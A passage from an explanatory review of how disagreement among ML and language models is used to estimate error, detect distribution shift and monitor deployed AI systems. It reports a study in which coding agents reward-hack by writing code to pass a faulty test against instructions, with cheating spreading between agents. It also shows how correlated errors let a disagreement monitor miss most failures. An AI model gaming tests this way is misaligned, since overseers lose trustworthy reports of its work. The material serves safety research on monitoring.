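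Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) used this equation in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* to test what disagreement adds to a single network's uncertainty. Their ensembles disagreed more on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, as the first claim about disagreement predicts. But among images on which single networks were equally uncertain, the ensembles disagreed nearly as much on familiar images as on unfamiliar ones, so a single network's uncertainty would have given much the same warning. The result also held for ensembles that combined different network designs.

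### Estimating an error rate without labels

Disagreement can also help estimate how often a classifier is wrong. Two networks that are each wrong on 10 per cent of inputs could disagree on 0 to 20 per cent of them, depending on how often they make the same mistakes. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained pairs of networks on the same images from different random starts and found that the disagreement rate nearly equalled the error rate. The error was at most about 1.3 times the disagreement. Measuring disagreement requires no labels, so a user could estimate a classifier's accuracy on new images that nobody has identified.

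Jiang and colleagues proved that the two rates are equal on average if the ensemble is well calibrated. Suppose developers train the same network many times, and let $q_k$ be the share of these training runs that put a given image in category $k$. Two runs chosen at random disagree about the image with probability

$$1-\sum_k q_k^2$$

The ensemble is calibrated if a category chosen by a share $q$ of the runs is correct in a share $q$ of such cases. A run picked at random then chooses category $k$ with probability $q_k$, and that choice is correct with probability $q_k$, so the run's chance of error is also $1-\sum_k q_k^2$.

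Suppose 80 per cent of the runs choose "cat" and 20 per cent choose "dog" for every image in a group. Two runs then disagree on 32 per cent of the images, on average. If 80 per cent of the images show cats, the average run is also wrong on 32 per cent. If only half show cats, the average run is wrong on 50 per cent, but the disagreement is still 32 per cent because it does not depend on the right answers. If all the runs choose "cat" for every image, they never disagree, however many of the images show dogs.

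Calibration is least certain when inputs change. Jiang and colleagues trained networks on one style of picture (photos, art, cartoons or sketches) and tested them on the others. For networks first trained on a large, general collection of photos, the disagreement rate and the error rate stayed close for all 12 changes of style except photos to cartoons, photos to sketches and sketches to photos.

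Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, argued that the method is circular. To rely on it for new data, a user must know that the ensemble is calibrated on those data, but checking this requires labels, which the user could use to measure the error directly. In their tests with 25 networks, calibration got worse as disagreement increased, even on familiar images, and it was worse overall on unfamiliar ones. Still, the error rate rose almost linearly with disagreement, so disagreement could help a user choose which images to check even when it gave the wrong error rate.

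Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to correct the estimate for many changes in the data. They compared hundreds of networks on familiar and new data. In many cases, the accuracy of the networks on new data followed a straight line when plotted against their accuracy on familiar data, after both had gone through $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal distribution function. The rate of agreement between pairs of networks followed nearly the same line. A user can therefore fit the line to agreement, which needs no labels, and apply it to accuracy:

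$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy on new data}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy on familiar data}) + b$$

For one newly collected set of photos, agreement between networks gave $a = 0.857$ and $b = -0.205$. With these values, the formula predicts that a network with 95 per cent accuracy on familiar photos will have about 88.6 per cent accuracy on the new ones. The line that Baek and colleagues fitted to the actual accuracies gives 87.9 per cent.

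The table shows how far the estimates were from the true accuracy on average, in percentage points. The estimates come from a refined version of the method that also accounts for how much each network agrees with the others.

| New data | Estimate from the line | Agreement rate used directly |
|---|---|---|
| Newly collected photos | 1.1 | 6.0 |
| Satellite images | 1.3 | 9.0 |
| Slides of cancer tissue | 5.5 | 6.8 |
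| Wildlife camera images | 5.0 | 7.4 |

For the tissue slides and wildlife images, neither accuracy nor agreement followed a line closely. A user could have seen the poor fit from agreement alone and known not to trust the estimate. However, the match between the two lines has been observed in neural networks but not proven, and Baek and colleagues did not find it in other kinds of classifier.

These estimates give only the average error over a whole set of inputs. A hospital might learn that a classifier's accuracy had fallen from 95 to 88 per cent without learning which patients had received a wrong result.

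### Training models to disagree on new inputs

Ordinary training doesn't push networks to differ on unfamiliar inputs, so they may agree there by chance or because they share a design. Researchers can instead train extra models to disagree wherever the known data allow it. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) introduces a test based on this idea, the Detectron, which checks whether a batch of new, unlabelled inputs differs from a classifier's training data.

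1. Train a second classifier $g$, of the same type as $f$, to fit the original labelled data and to contradict $f$ on the new batch.
2. Set aside the new inputs on which $g$ contradicts $f$, and train another classifier to contradict $f$ on the rest. Repeat until five classifiers exist or no inputs remain.
3. Calculate the test statistic $\phi$, the share of the batch on which at least one of these classifiers contradicts $f$.
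4. Repeat the whole procedure 100 times with batches of familiar inputs that $f$ did not see in training, to find out how large $\phi$ becomes by chance.
5. Raise an alarm if $\phi$ for the new batch is larger than 95 per cent of the values from familiar batches.

In the first step, training minimises the usual penalty for errors on the labelled data plus a penalty for agreeing with $f$ on the new batch. For a new input $x$ and $N$ categories, the second penalty is

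$$-\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{c \neq f(x)} \log g_c(x)$$

where $g_c(x)$ is the probability that $g$ gives to category $c$. It is smallest when $g$ gives no probability to the answer from $f$ and divides it evenly among the other categories. Each new input has a weight of 1 divided by the batch size plus one. In a batch of 20, contradicting $f$ on every input is therefore worth slightly less than getting one more labelled example right, so fitting the known data always comes first.

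The temperature rules in wheat models show why this works. A modeller could easily write a rule that fits the existing field trials but gives a different result at 34°C. It would be harder to do this at 20°C. If it is easy to contradict $f$ on a new batch without losing accuracy on the known data, the known data do not determine the right answers for that batch.

Ginsberg and colleagues tested this on newly collected photos, on tissue slides from other hospitals and on heart disease records from other health systems. In all three cases, the original classifiers were much less accurate on the new data. The table gives the percentage of batches of 10, 20 and 50 inputs in which each method detected the change, at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent on familiar batches. Entropy measures how evenly the averaged probabilities are divided among the categories.

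| Method | Photos | Tissue slides | Heart records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deep ensemble, disagreement | 23, 40, 74 | 10, 11, 13 | 2, 0, 32 |
| Ordinary deep ensemble, entropy | 33, 52, 68 | 14, 26, 82 | 13, 32, 64 |
| Detectron, disagreement | 37, 54, 83 | 97, 100, 96 | 24, 57, 82 |
| Detectron, entropy | 35, 56, 92 | 97, 100, 100 | 45, 88, 100 |

The tissue slides show the difference best. With 50 slides, disagreement in an ordinary deep ensemble detected the change in only 13 per cent of batches, hardly more than the false-alarm rate. With only 10 slides, the Detectron detected it in 97 per cent. Agreement among separately trained networks was therefore poor evidence that the slides were familiar. (The comparison on heart records is less clean, because the Detectron used decision trees there and the ensembles used neural networks.)

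The Detectron mainly tests the claim about unfamiliar inputs. Ginsberg and colleagues proved, for an idealised version, that enough extra disagreement on new data means the inputs have changed. But the proof doesn't show how many answers are wrong, and the test cannot detect a change in the right answers if the inputs look the same, as in the season when rust destroyed part of the wheat. Ginsberg and colleagues also found some evidence that disagreement is linked to error. As they removed the photos on which the new classifiers contradicted $f$, accuracy on the remaining photos rose, so the removed photos included many of the mistakes.

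If training continues too long, the new classifiers learn to disagree with $f$ on familiar inputs as well, and the test can no longer distinguish the two kinds of batch. The test also takes more computing than simpler ones, because developers have to train new classifiers for each batch.

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, used a similar classifier $g$ to estimate the largest error that $f$ is likely to make on new data. They train $g$ to agree with $f$ on familiar data and to disagree with it on new data. Leaving aside a correction for the size of the sample, the limit is

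$$\text{error}_{\text{new}} \le \text{error}_{\text{familiar}} + (\text{disagreement}_{\text{new}} - \text{disagreement}_{\text{familiar}})$$

Suppose $f$ is wrong on 5 per cent of familiar inputs, and $g$ contradicts it on 4 per cent of familiar inputs and 19 per cent of new ones. The error of $f$ on new inputs should then be at most 20 per cent, which is its 5 per cent error on familiar inputs plus the 15-point rise in disagreement. This assumes that the error of $f$ rises no more than its disagreement with $g$ does. The assumption is plausible because $g$ is trained to make that disagreement rise as much as possible, while nobody chose the right answers to contradict $f$. The title includes the word "almost" because the bound depends on this assumption.

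The limit also depends on finding a $g$ that disagrees as much as possible. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, a paper from December 2025, shows that the penalties researchers had used to train $g$ can lead to underestimates of the possible disagreement. If training in the example above produced a $g$ that contradicted $f$ on only 9 per cent of new inputs, the limit would fall to 10 per cent, but the true error could be higher. The paper proposes a different penalty to avoid this.

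*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) describes a monitor called D3M. Unlike the Detectron, it needs no training data once the classifier is in use, which could help where privacy rules restrict access to old patient records. It is also meant to ignore input changes that do not make the classifier less accurate. The trade-off was that its detection rate varied more between runs and depended on careful choice of settings.

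### Asking one language model several times

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually picking each token at random according to probabilities it has calculated. A user can therefore ask the same question ten times and see whether the answers differ. This is similar to an initial-condition ensemble in weather forecasting, because the same model produces every answer and only the random choices differ.

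Sampling a model repeatedly reveals an error only if the model's probability is spread over several answers. If a model gives one wrong answer with 95 per cent probability, ten samples will all give that answer about 60 per cent of the time, and a majority of them will almost always give it.

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested this on answers to which the models gave a probability of at least 95 per cent. It reports AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one. AUROC is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. Comparing repeated samples was close to useless, with an AUROC of 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen-8B. In a related test, over 68 per cent of the errors persisted when the same model answered ten times.

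The models' internal probabilities contained more information. A score based on how the remaining probability was spread over other tokens reached 0.686 and 0.732. This score can help find confident errors without a second model, but it requires access to probabilities that users of commercial models may not have.

Inconsistency can also mislead, since a model may answer one wording of a question correctly and another incorrectly. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh and Shokri (2026) varied the prompts in tests such as Med-HALT, a medical benchmark, and found inconsistency rates above 50 per cent. They conclude that existing methods for detecting false statements detect inconsistency instead of error.

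### What a second language model adds

A different language model may have learned from other data and may not give the same wrong answer. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks that required long answers. It measured how similar in meaning one model's answers were to each other, and subtracted the similarity between answers from different models. The distance between crop models in the Expert-N library allows for scatter within each model in much the same way.

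When a model gave consistent answers to the same question, other models disagreed with it more often if it was wrong than if it was right. Adding disagreement between models to the usual measure, which compares one model's repeated answers, improved both the ranking of answers by reliability and the decisions about when to withhold them.

*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a team that was translating code with a language model and tried a second model to save money. The two models' translations of one piece of code behaved differently, which exposed an error in a translation the team had already accepted. *Beyond Leaderboards* treats disagreement as strong evidence that something needs checking, but agreement as only weak evidence of correctness, because models share training data.

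Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested a cheaper method, in which the second model does not write an answer of its own. It reads the first model's answer and calculates how probable each token was. For a question $x$ and an answer with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the score, called cross-model perplexity, is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_v(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\right)$$

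where $p_v$ is the second model's probability. If the second model gives each token a probability of 50 per cent, the score is 2, and if it gives each token 1 per cent, the score is 100. In one example, a model gave 1942 as the year in which the United States entered the Second World War. The second model gave that year a low probability, so the score was high. Gorbett and Jana also calculated cross-model entropy, which measures how uncertain the second model is at each position, whatever token the first model wrote there.

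They paired seven models from five families, the largest with 8 billion parameters, and tested them on four sets of questions. The table gives the average AUROC for pairs in which the second model was over 5 percentage points more accurate than the first.

| Warning score | Multiple choice | Trivia with a text to consult | Trivia without a text | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differences among ten answers from the first model | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
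| Cross-model perplexity | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Cross-model entropy | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Second model's own answer differs | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Second model judges whether the answer is right | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Cross-model perplexity helped most on multiple-choice questions, where its AUROC averaged 0.73 over all model pairs, compared with 0.60 for the first model's own entropy. The gain on maths problems was small (0.62 against 0.58). On trivia questions without an accompanying text, the first model's own entropy did slightly better than either cross-model score. Comparing the two models' answers worked best on three of the four sets, but it takes more computation because the second model has to write an answer. Asking the second model whether the answer was right was close to useless on most questions.

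The high figure for maths should be read with some caution. In one pair, the first model solved 37 per cent of the problems and the second solved 90 per cent. When their answers differed, the first model was almost always wrong, but a user with access to the second model could have used its answers instead.

Gorbett and Jana also looked at whether the second model had to be better than the first. On multiple-choice questions it did not seem to matter, because pairs with similar accuracy did as well as pairs with a large accuracy gap. In the best case, Qwen-7B checked answers from OLMo-7B, a model of the same size from another family. Cross-model perplexity reached an AUROC of 0.90, while OLMo-7B's own entropy did no better than chance. But Qwen-7B was 15 points more accurate than OLMo-7B, so this case does not test whether an equally accurate checker would work as well.

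On trivia questions that came with a text, a better second model did help. The average AUROC was 0.78 for pairs with a large gap in accuracy and 0.59 for pairs with a small one. When Qwen-7B checked Mistral-7B, whose accuracy was within one point of its own, the AUROC fell to 0.42, so wrong answers tended to look safer than right ones. Mistral-7B's own entropy gave an AUROC of 0.85 on the same questions. Unusual phrasing can also cause false alarms, because a correct answer worded that way may get a low probability.

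Cross-model perplexity rises mainly when only the first model is wrong. For one pair of models answering multiple-choice questions, its average in such cases was 154 times its average when both models were right, and about nine times its average across the other three outcomes, which include both models being wrong. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) points out that an error both models share raises no alarm.

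These language-model tests all concern error and do not compare familiar questions with unfamiliar ones, so they do not show whether language models disagree more when a question is unlike their training data. Gorbett and Jana also did not test a second model less accurate than the first. Developers of the most capable models will often have to use a second model that is less accurate or about equally accurate, and the trivia results suggest that disagreement may then be a much weaker warning.

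## Errors that language models share

A second language model can expose an error only if it does not make the same one. How often both are wrong depends on how accurate each model is and how strongly their errors are correlated.

### How error rates and correlation determine false agreement

Suppose two models each judge whether a claim is true. Let $E_1$ be 1 when the first model is wrong and 0 when it is right, and define $E_2$ in the same way for the second. The average of $E_1$ is the first model's error rate $p_1$, and its variance is $p_1(1-p_1)$. The covariance of $E_1$ and $E_2$ is the rate at which both models are wrong minus $p_1p_2$, the rate that independent errors would give. The error correlation $r$ is this covariance divided by the two standard deviations, so

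$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1p_2 + r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

When only two verdicts are possible, two models that are both wrong must agree, so the rate at which both are wrong is also the rate of false agreement. Gorbett and colleagues apply the formula to false claims, which a model gets wrong by accepting them.

The two models cannot both be wrong more often than the more accurate one is wrong, so the upper limit is the smaller of $p_1$ and $p_2$. Disagreement exposes the rest of each model's errors, a share of 1 minus the false-agreement rate divided by that model's error rate. For error rates of 10 and 5 per cent, the formula gives:

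| Error correlation | Both wrong | Exposed errors of the better model | Exposed errors of the worse model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 77% | 88% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 3.8% | 25% | 62% |
| 0.69 (the maximum) | 5.0% | 0% | 50% |

Even when the models' errors have a correlation of 0.3, comparing their answers misses half of the better model's errors. For questions with more than two possible answers, the false-agreement rate is the formula's rate multiplied by the share of joint errors in which both models give the same wrong answer.

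### How often models choose the same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used data from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models make the same error. On Stanford's Helm, which had answers from 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected from random choices among the wrong options. On the leaderboard run by the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, which had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

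Models from the same developer agreed on errors more often, by 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on Helm. Accuracy mattered more on Helm, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on errors 13.5 percentage points more often. Some of this could come from mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly count as sharing an error, and such cases make up a larger share of an accurate model's apparent errors.

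Shared errors also distort grading. Kim and colleagues used language models as judges, counting another model's answer as right if it matched the judge's own. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same developer, because they accepted wrong answers they had also given. They underrated more accurate models because they marked correct answers as wrong.

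*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) found even stronger agreement on errors. The study tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions, each with one right and three wrong options. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

A majority vote of the 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions. The average model scored 75 per cent and the best one, Gemini 3.1 Pro, 90.5 per cent. Fifteen independent models, each with an accuracy of 75 per cent, would reach about 98 per cent by majority vote, so the weak models in the pool don't alone explain why the vote scored lower.

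Manrique and colleagues also grouped the models by how often they chose the same option. The groups reflected accuracy more than developer, and Claude Opus 4.5 was in a group with Gemini 3.1 Pro rather than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Such agreement is weaker evidence of shared errors, because accurate models also agree whenever they are right.

### Pairing models from different families

If models from one developer share more errors, choosing a checker from another family seems sensible. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models came from five families and ranged from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters.

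Gorbett and colleagues took each model's verdicts on five sets of claims both from its text output and from probes. A probe is a simple classifier that uses the numbers a model computes internally to predict whether a claim is true. The mass-mean probe uses the difference between the model's average internal states for true and false claims, while the logistic probe fits a logistic regression to the same data.

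| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, mass-mean probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| False agreement, mass-mean probe | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Error correlation, logistic probe | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False agreement, logistic probe | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation with both probes, but it reduced false agreement by only one percentage point with the mass-mean probe and not at all with the logistic probe. The comparison is slightly unfair to mixed pairs, because two families contained only one model each, and those two models were less accurate than average and could appear only in mixed pairs. When Gorbett and colleagues left them out, false agreement with the logistic probe was 8.4 per cent for both mixed and same-family pairs. The one-point reduction with the mass-mean probe remained, but it was no longer statistically clear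 among models of similar size.

The small gain follows from the formula. Two models that are each wrong on 20 per cent of false claims, with an error correlation of 0.36, have a false-agreement rate of 9.8 per cent. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that rate to 8.2 per cent, while lowering both error rates to 17 per cent, with the correlation still at 0.36, reduces it to 8.0 per cent. A slightly more accurate pair can therefore be as safe as a more diverse one, and a diverse pair loses its advantage if the new model is less accurate.

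False-agreement rates varied far more between individual pairs than between families, ranging from 0.5 to 29 per cent across pairs. On average, disagreement exposed only 43 per cent of the more accurate model's errors with the mass-mean probe and 39 per cent with the logistic one. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, a second program exposed at least 98 per cent of failures. Part of the gap comes from the language models' much higher error rates, and the rest comes from correlation between their errors. Even if their errors were independent, two models that are each wrong 20 per cent of the time would miss a fifth of each other's errors.

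Reading the models' internal states instead of their text lowered false agreement from 13.3 to 9.1 per cent with the mass-mean probe, after Gorbett and colleagues adjusted the text verdicts to accept as many claims as the probe did. Nearly all of this reduction came from greater accuracy, and the probes' errors were at least as correlated as those in the text.

### Finding shared errors without knowing the answers

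Measuring false agreement normally requires the right answers, which users of a deployed system do not have. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to prove that some shared errors exist without them. They pair each claim with an opposite, so that exactly one of the two is true, and ask both models about each claim separately. One such pair consists of the claims that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them. If both models accept both claims, they have both accepted the same false claim, whichever one it is. Therefore

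$$P(\text{both models accept both claims}) \le \text{false-agreement rate}$$

Suppose two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, both also accept the true claim. The method then gives a lower bound of 6 per cent for the false-agreement rate, which is actually 10 per cent.

In the other four pairs, at least one model accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which Gorbett and colleagues call a flip. When both models flip, their answers agree just as they would if both were correct. Further analysis of the same verdicts cannot reveal these shared errors, because the verdicts would be identical if the claim both models accepted were true.

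After the same adjustment for how many claims the models accepted, the method detected 30 to 78 per cent of false agreements in their text, depending on the data. For the probes, the range was 5 to 77 per cent. The method is least useful for models trained to be consistent, which seldom contradict themselves even when they are wrong. The limit also fails if a pair is badly written and both of its claims are true.

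Gorbett and colleagues also trained a classifier to find the false claims among those that both models had accepted. With the mass-mean probe, its AUROC was 0.82 on the kind of data it was trained on but about 0.65 on new kinds. Using both models' internal states worked no better than using one model's. A probe trained only to recognise true claims did best, with an AUROC of 0.90. This suggests that a more accurate checker finds more shared errors than a close comparison of two weak ones.

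### What nine judges are worth

Developers often use several models as a panel of judges, expecting the models' errors to cancel out. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer for each of the 1,000 items.

The judges' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.39. The nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones by the formula for the effective number of models, and adding more similar judges could not raise this above 2.6. The majority verdict was right on 72.0 per cent of the items, and the best single judge on 71.8 per cent. A majority of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right on about 94 per cent. Across four data sets, more sophisticated ways of combining the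 votes closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the majority's actual accuracy and the accuracy expected from independent judges.

By the same measure, ten human labels per item were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones. This comparison favours people because the answer key was their own majority view, which makes it hard for most of them to be marked wrong on the same item.

Disagreement among the nine judges was still informative:

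| | Items | Wrong majority verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| All nine judges agree | 319 | 9.1% |
| At least one judge disagrees | 681 | 36.9% |

Flagging every item with any disagreement would have caught about 250 of the 280 wrong verdicts, but people would have had to review 68 per cent of all items. The 29 wrong verdicts that would have passed are few compared with the total, but far more than independent judges would have produced. Kohli estimates that if the judges had been independent, only about 0.02 per cent of unanimous verdicts would have been wrong.

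Choosing judges from different model families did not make them independent. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A panel with only the best judge from each family was equivalent to 1.9 independent judges. Asking all nine judges to reason step by step also lowered the equivalent number of independent judges to 1.9.

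Kohli tested whether the judges failed together because some items were hard, and found that difficulty explained only 7 per cent of the shortfall in accuracy. But Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about an item. Some items may be easy for people and hard for models, so difficulty, the explanation from software, could account for more of the shortfall than 7 per cent.

### When every model is wrong

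A system can combine models by voting, or with a router that picks one model for each question. Chen (2026) points out in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that any system that returns one of its models' answers must be wrong when all the models are wrong. If this happens on a share $\beta$ of questions, the system's accuracy cannot exceed $1-\beta$.

Correlations between pairs of models do not determine $\beta$ once there are three or more models. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of the questions, and the error correlation of every pair is zero. The rate at which all three fail could still take several values:

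| How the errors fall | All three wrong |
|---|---|
| Independently | 12.5% |
| No model or exactly two are wrong on each question | 0% |
| Exactly one or all three are wrong on each question | 25% |

(In the last two rows, the four possible patterns are equally common.) A developer who wants to know $\beta$ therefore has to count the questions that every model gets wrong.

Chen at first found that all 67 models tested, from 21 providers, failed on 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2 per cent. A later audit, reported on the project's website, *CO · FAILURE* (2026), traced 16 of the 17 to grading mistakes and one to a cut-off answer. In one case the expected answer was "864 inches²", which no model's response could match. The corrected count is 0 of 330, so the true rate for such problems is probably below 1 per cent. The audit also removed a reported shared failure on science questions posed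 without answer options, because most of those questions made no sense without them. Across all the benchmarks, every model still failed on only one question, which reviewers found ambiguous.

In the statistics, grading mistakes look the same as shared errors, and flawed questions can too. Only five of the Colombian law questions were failed by all 15 models, and of those five, one required a document that the models did not have and another was ambiguous.

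With so many models, at least one was right on 98.4 per cent of the law questions, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent. The difficulty is knowing which model is right. Using disagreement as an alarm would not have solved this, because some models were right and others wrong on two-thirds of the questions.

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, derived how well even the best method of combining answers can do when it has only the answers to go on. They imagine that each model has a score for every question and is wrong when the score falls below a threshold. The scores are normally distributed, and those of any two models have a correlation $\rho$. If every model has accuracy $\alpha$, the error rate with unlimited models falls only to

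$$\Phi\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is again the normal distribution function. On yes-or-no medical questions, Turkmen and colleagues estimated $\rho$ at about 0.7 to 0.8 within a family and 0.4 to 0.5 between families. (This correlation of hidden scores is higher than the correlation of the errors themselves, so the figures are not comparable with those of Gorbett and colleagues.) For models with 80 per cent accuracy, the formula gives a minimum error of about 17 per cent at $\rho = 0.75$ and 10 per cent at $\rho = 0.45$. Lower correlation thus helps a large panel more than a pair.

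### Choosing models for their differences

Whether two models belong to the same family is only a rough guide to how differently they fail, and a better measure might produce more useful combinations of models. Tieman and Markou (2026) offer the best evidence for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and ran them through a file-compression program. If two answers take up much less space when compressed together than separately, they share patterns. They compared the result with that for shuffled versions of the same answers to remove the effects of length and character frequency.

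Pairs that differed more by this measure shared somewhat fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, none of which had supplied the prompts. Tieman and Markou then scored every possible group of five models, selected the 200 most diverse and compared them with equally accurate groups under majority vote:

| Per 100 questions | Most diverse groups | Equally accurate groups |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong majority answers | 11.4 | 12.7 |
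| Correct majority answers | 72.4 | 71.6 |

The diverse groups gave 1.3 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions (95 per cent interval 0.35 to 2.17), a reduction of about a tenth. Choosing models whose answers differed in meaning helped less. When Tieman and Markou required four of the five models to agree, the diverse groups left more questions unanswered but were no more accurate on those they answered. Diverse groups may still be useful to someone who can send unanswered questions to a person and afford the extra reviews.

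Diversity can also reduce accuracy. Turkmen and colleagues compared three ways of choosing five models for the medical questions. The five most accurate models had an error rate of 17.0 per cent. A method that added whichever model contributed the most new information about the right answer selected strong models from several developers and had an error rate of 16.3 per cent. A method that penalised models for giving similar answers picked weak models early and levelled off at about 17.3 per cent.

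### How contact between agents removes independence

All of these measurements come from models that answered separately, and Knight and Leveson told their programmers not to discuss the project. But AI agents (language models that use tools to carry out tasks) often read and build on one another's work.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how this affects cheating in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents solved programming problems that each had one faulty test, which correct code would fail. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the test. Some agents instead violated their instructions by writing code to pass the faulty test.

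Seven per cent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94 per cent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. These figures give a rough estimate of how much sharing work could increase false agreement. If two agents each cheated independently on 7 per cent of problems, both would cheat on 0.5 per cent. If the second agent first saw the other's accepted work, both would cheat on 6.6 per cent. The correlation between their cheating would rise from zero to about 0.76, and comparing the two agents would expose only 6 per cent of the first agent's cheating.

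Cheats influenced later agents even when a reviewer had rejected them. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34 per cent of the agents who saw them in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, went on to cheat. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat may act as permission, and that any cheat also shows the next agent a method that passes the test. Separate evidence supports the first explanation. When single agents were told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents who saw only an empty record.

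Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12 per cent, compared with 30 per cent without warnings.

The effect did not carry over when the networks moved on to a second problem, where none of the 3,055 agents cheated. In a separate experiment, however, agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation cheated on a new problem 70 per cent of the time, against 32 per cent for those that had not. Models also differed, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

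## Using disagreement to monitor a deployed AI system

Some developers already sell products in which one company's model checks another's. In April 2026 GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing code, added a reviewer called Rubber Duck to its coding agent. While a Claude model does the work, a GPT model reads its plans and code at a few key moments and lists possible problems. In May GitHub added the reverse, with a Claude model reviewing the work of GPT models (GitHub, 2026).

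On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the GPT reviewer closed 74.7 per cent of the performance gap between Sonnet alone and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6. In one case the reviewer flagged a new scheduler that would exit on starting, without running any jobs. GitHub did not compare the GPT reviewer with a second Claude model, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from using a reviewer from a different model family.

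Microsoft's post *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (2026) describes two designs for its research assistant. In Council, an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model each write a full report independently, and a judge model summarises where they agree and differ. In Critique, a second model reviews and improves the first one's draft. Over 100 research tasks, Critique scored 2.6 points higher on factual accuracy than a single model. The grader was OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which may have accepted errors that it shares with the OpenAI models in the product.

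OpenAI monitors its internal agents in layers: probes of a model's internal states, a model that reviews behaviour, agents that investigate, and human responders (*How we detect frontier model misalignment*, 2026).

Neither GitHub nor Microsoft reports how often both models miss the same error.

### An example with 10,000 decisions

A disagreement monitor flags an AI model's output for review when another model's answer differs. Suppose that a system makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions a week, such as whether an insurance policy covers a claim, and that a checker makes the same decisions separately. Both have an error rate of 5 per cent, and their error correlation is 0.3. Later, unfamiliar kinds of claim arrive. Both error rates rise to 20 per cent and the correlation rises to 0.85. The formula for false agreement gives:

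| | Familiar conditions | Unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|
| The system's errors | 500 | 2,000 |
| Decisions flagged | 665 | 480 |
| Errors caught | 332 | 240 |
| Errors missed | 168 | 1,760 |
| Flags that are real errors | 50% | 50% |
| Errors among unflagged decisions | 1.8% | 18.5% |

The system makes four times as many errors, but the number of flagged decisions falls by more than a quarter. Reviewers who look only at flagged decisions would not notice a problem, because half of those decisions are errors in both cases. They might conclude that the system had improved.

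The result depends on the correlation. If it had stayed at 0.3, the monitor would have flagged 2,240 decisions and caught 1,120 errors. At an error rate of 20 per cent, the monitor raises fewer alarms than before only if the correlation exceeds about 0.79.

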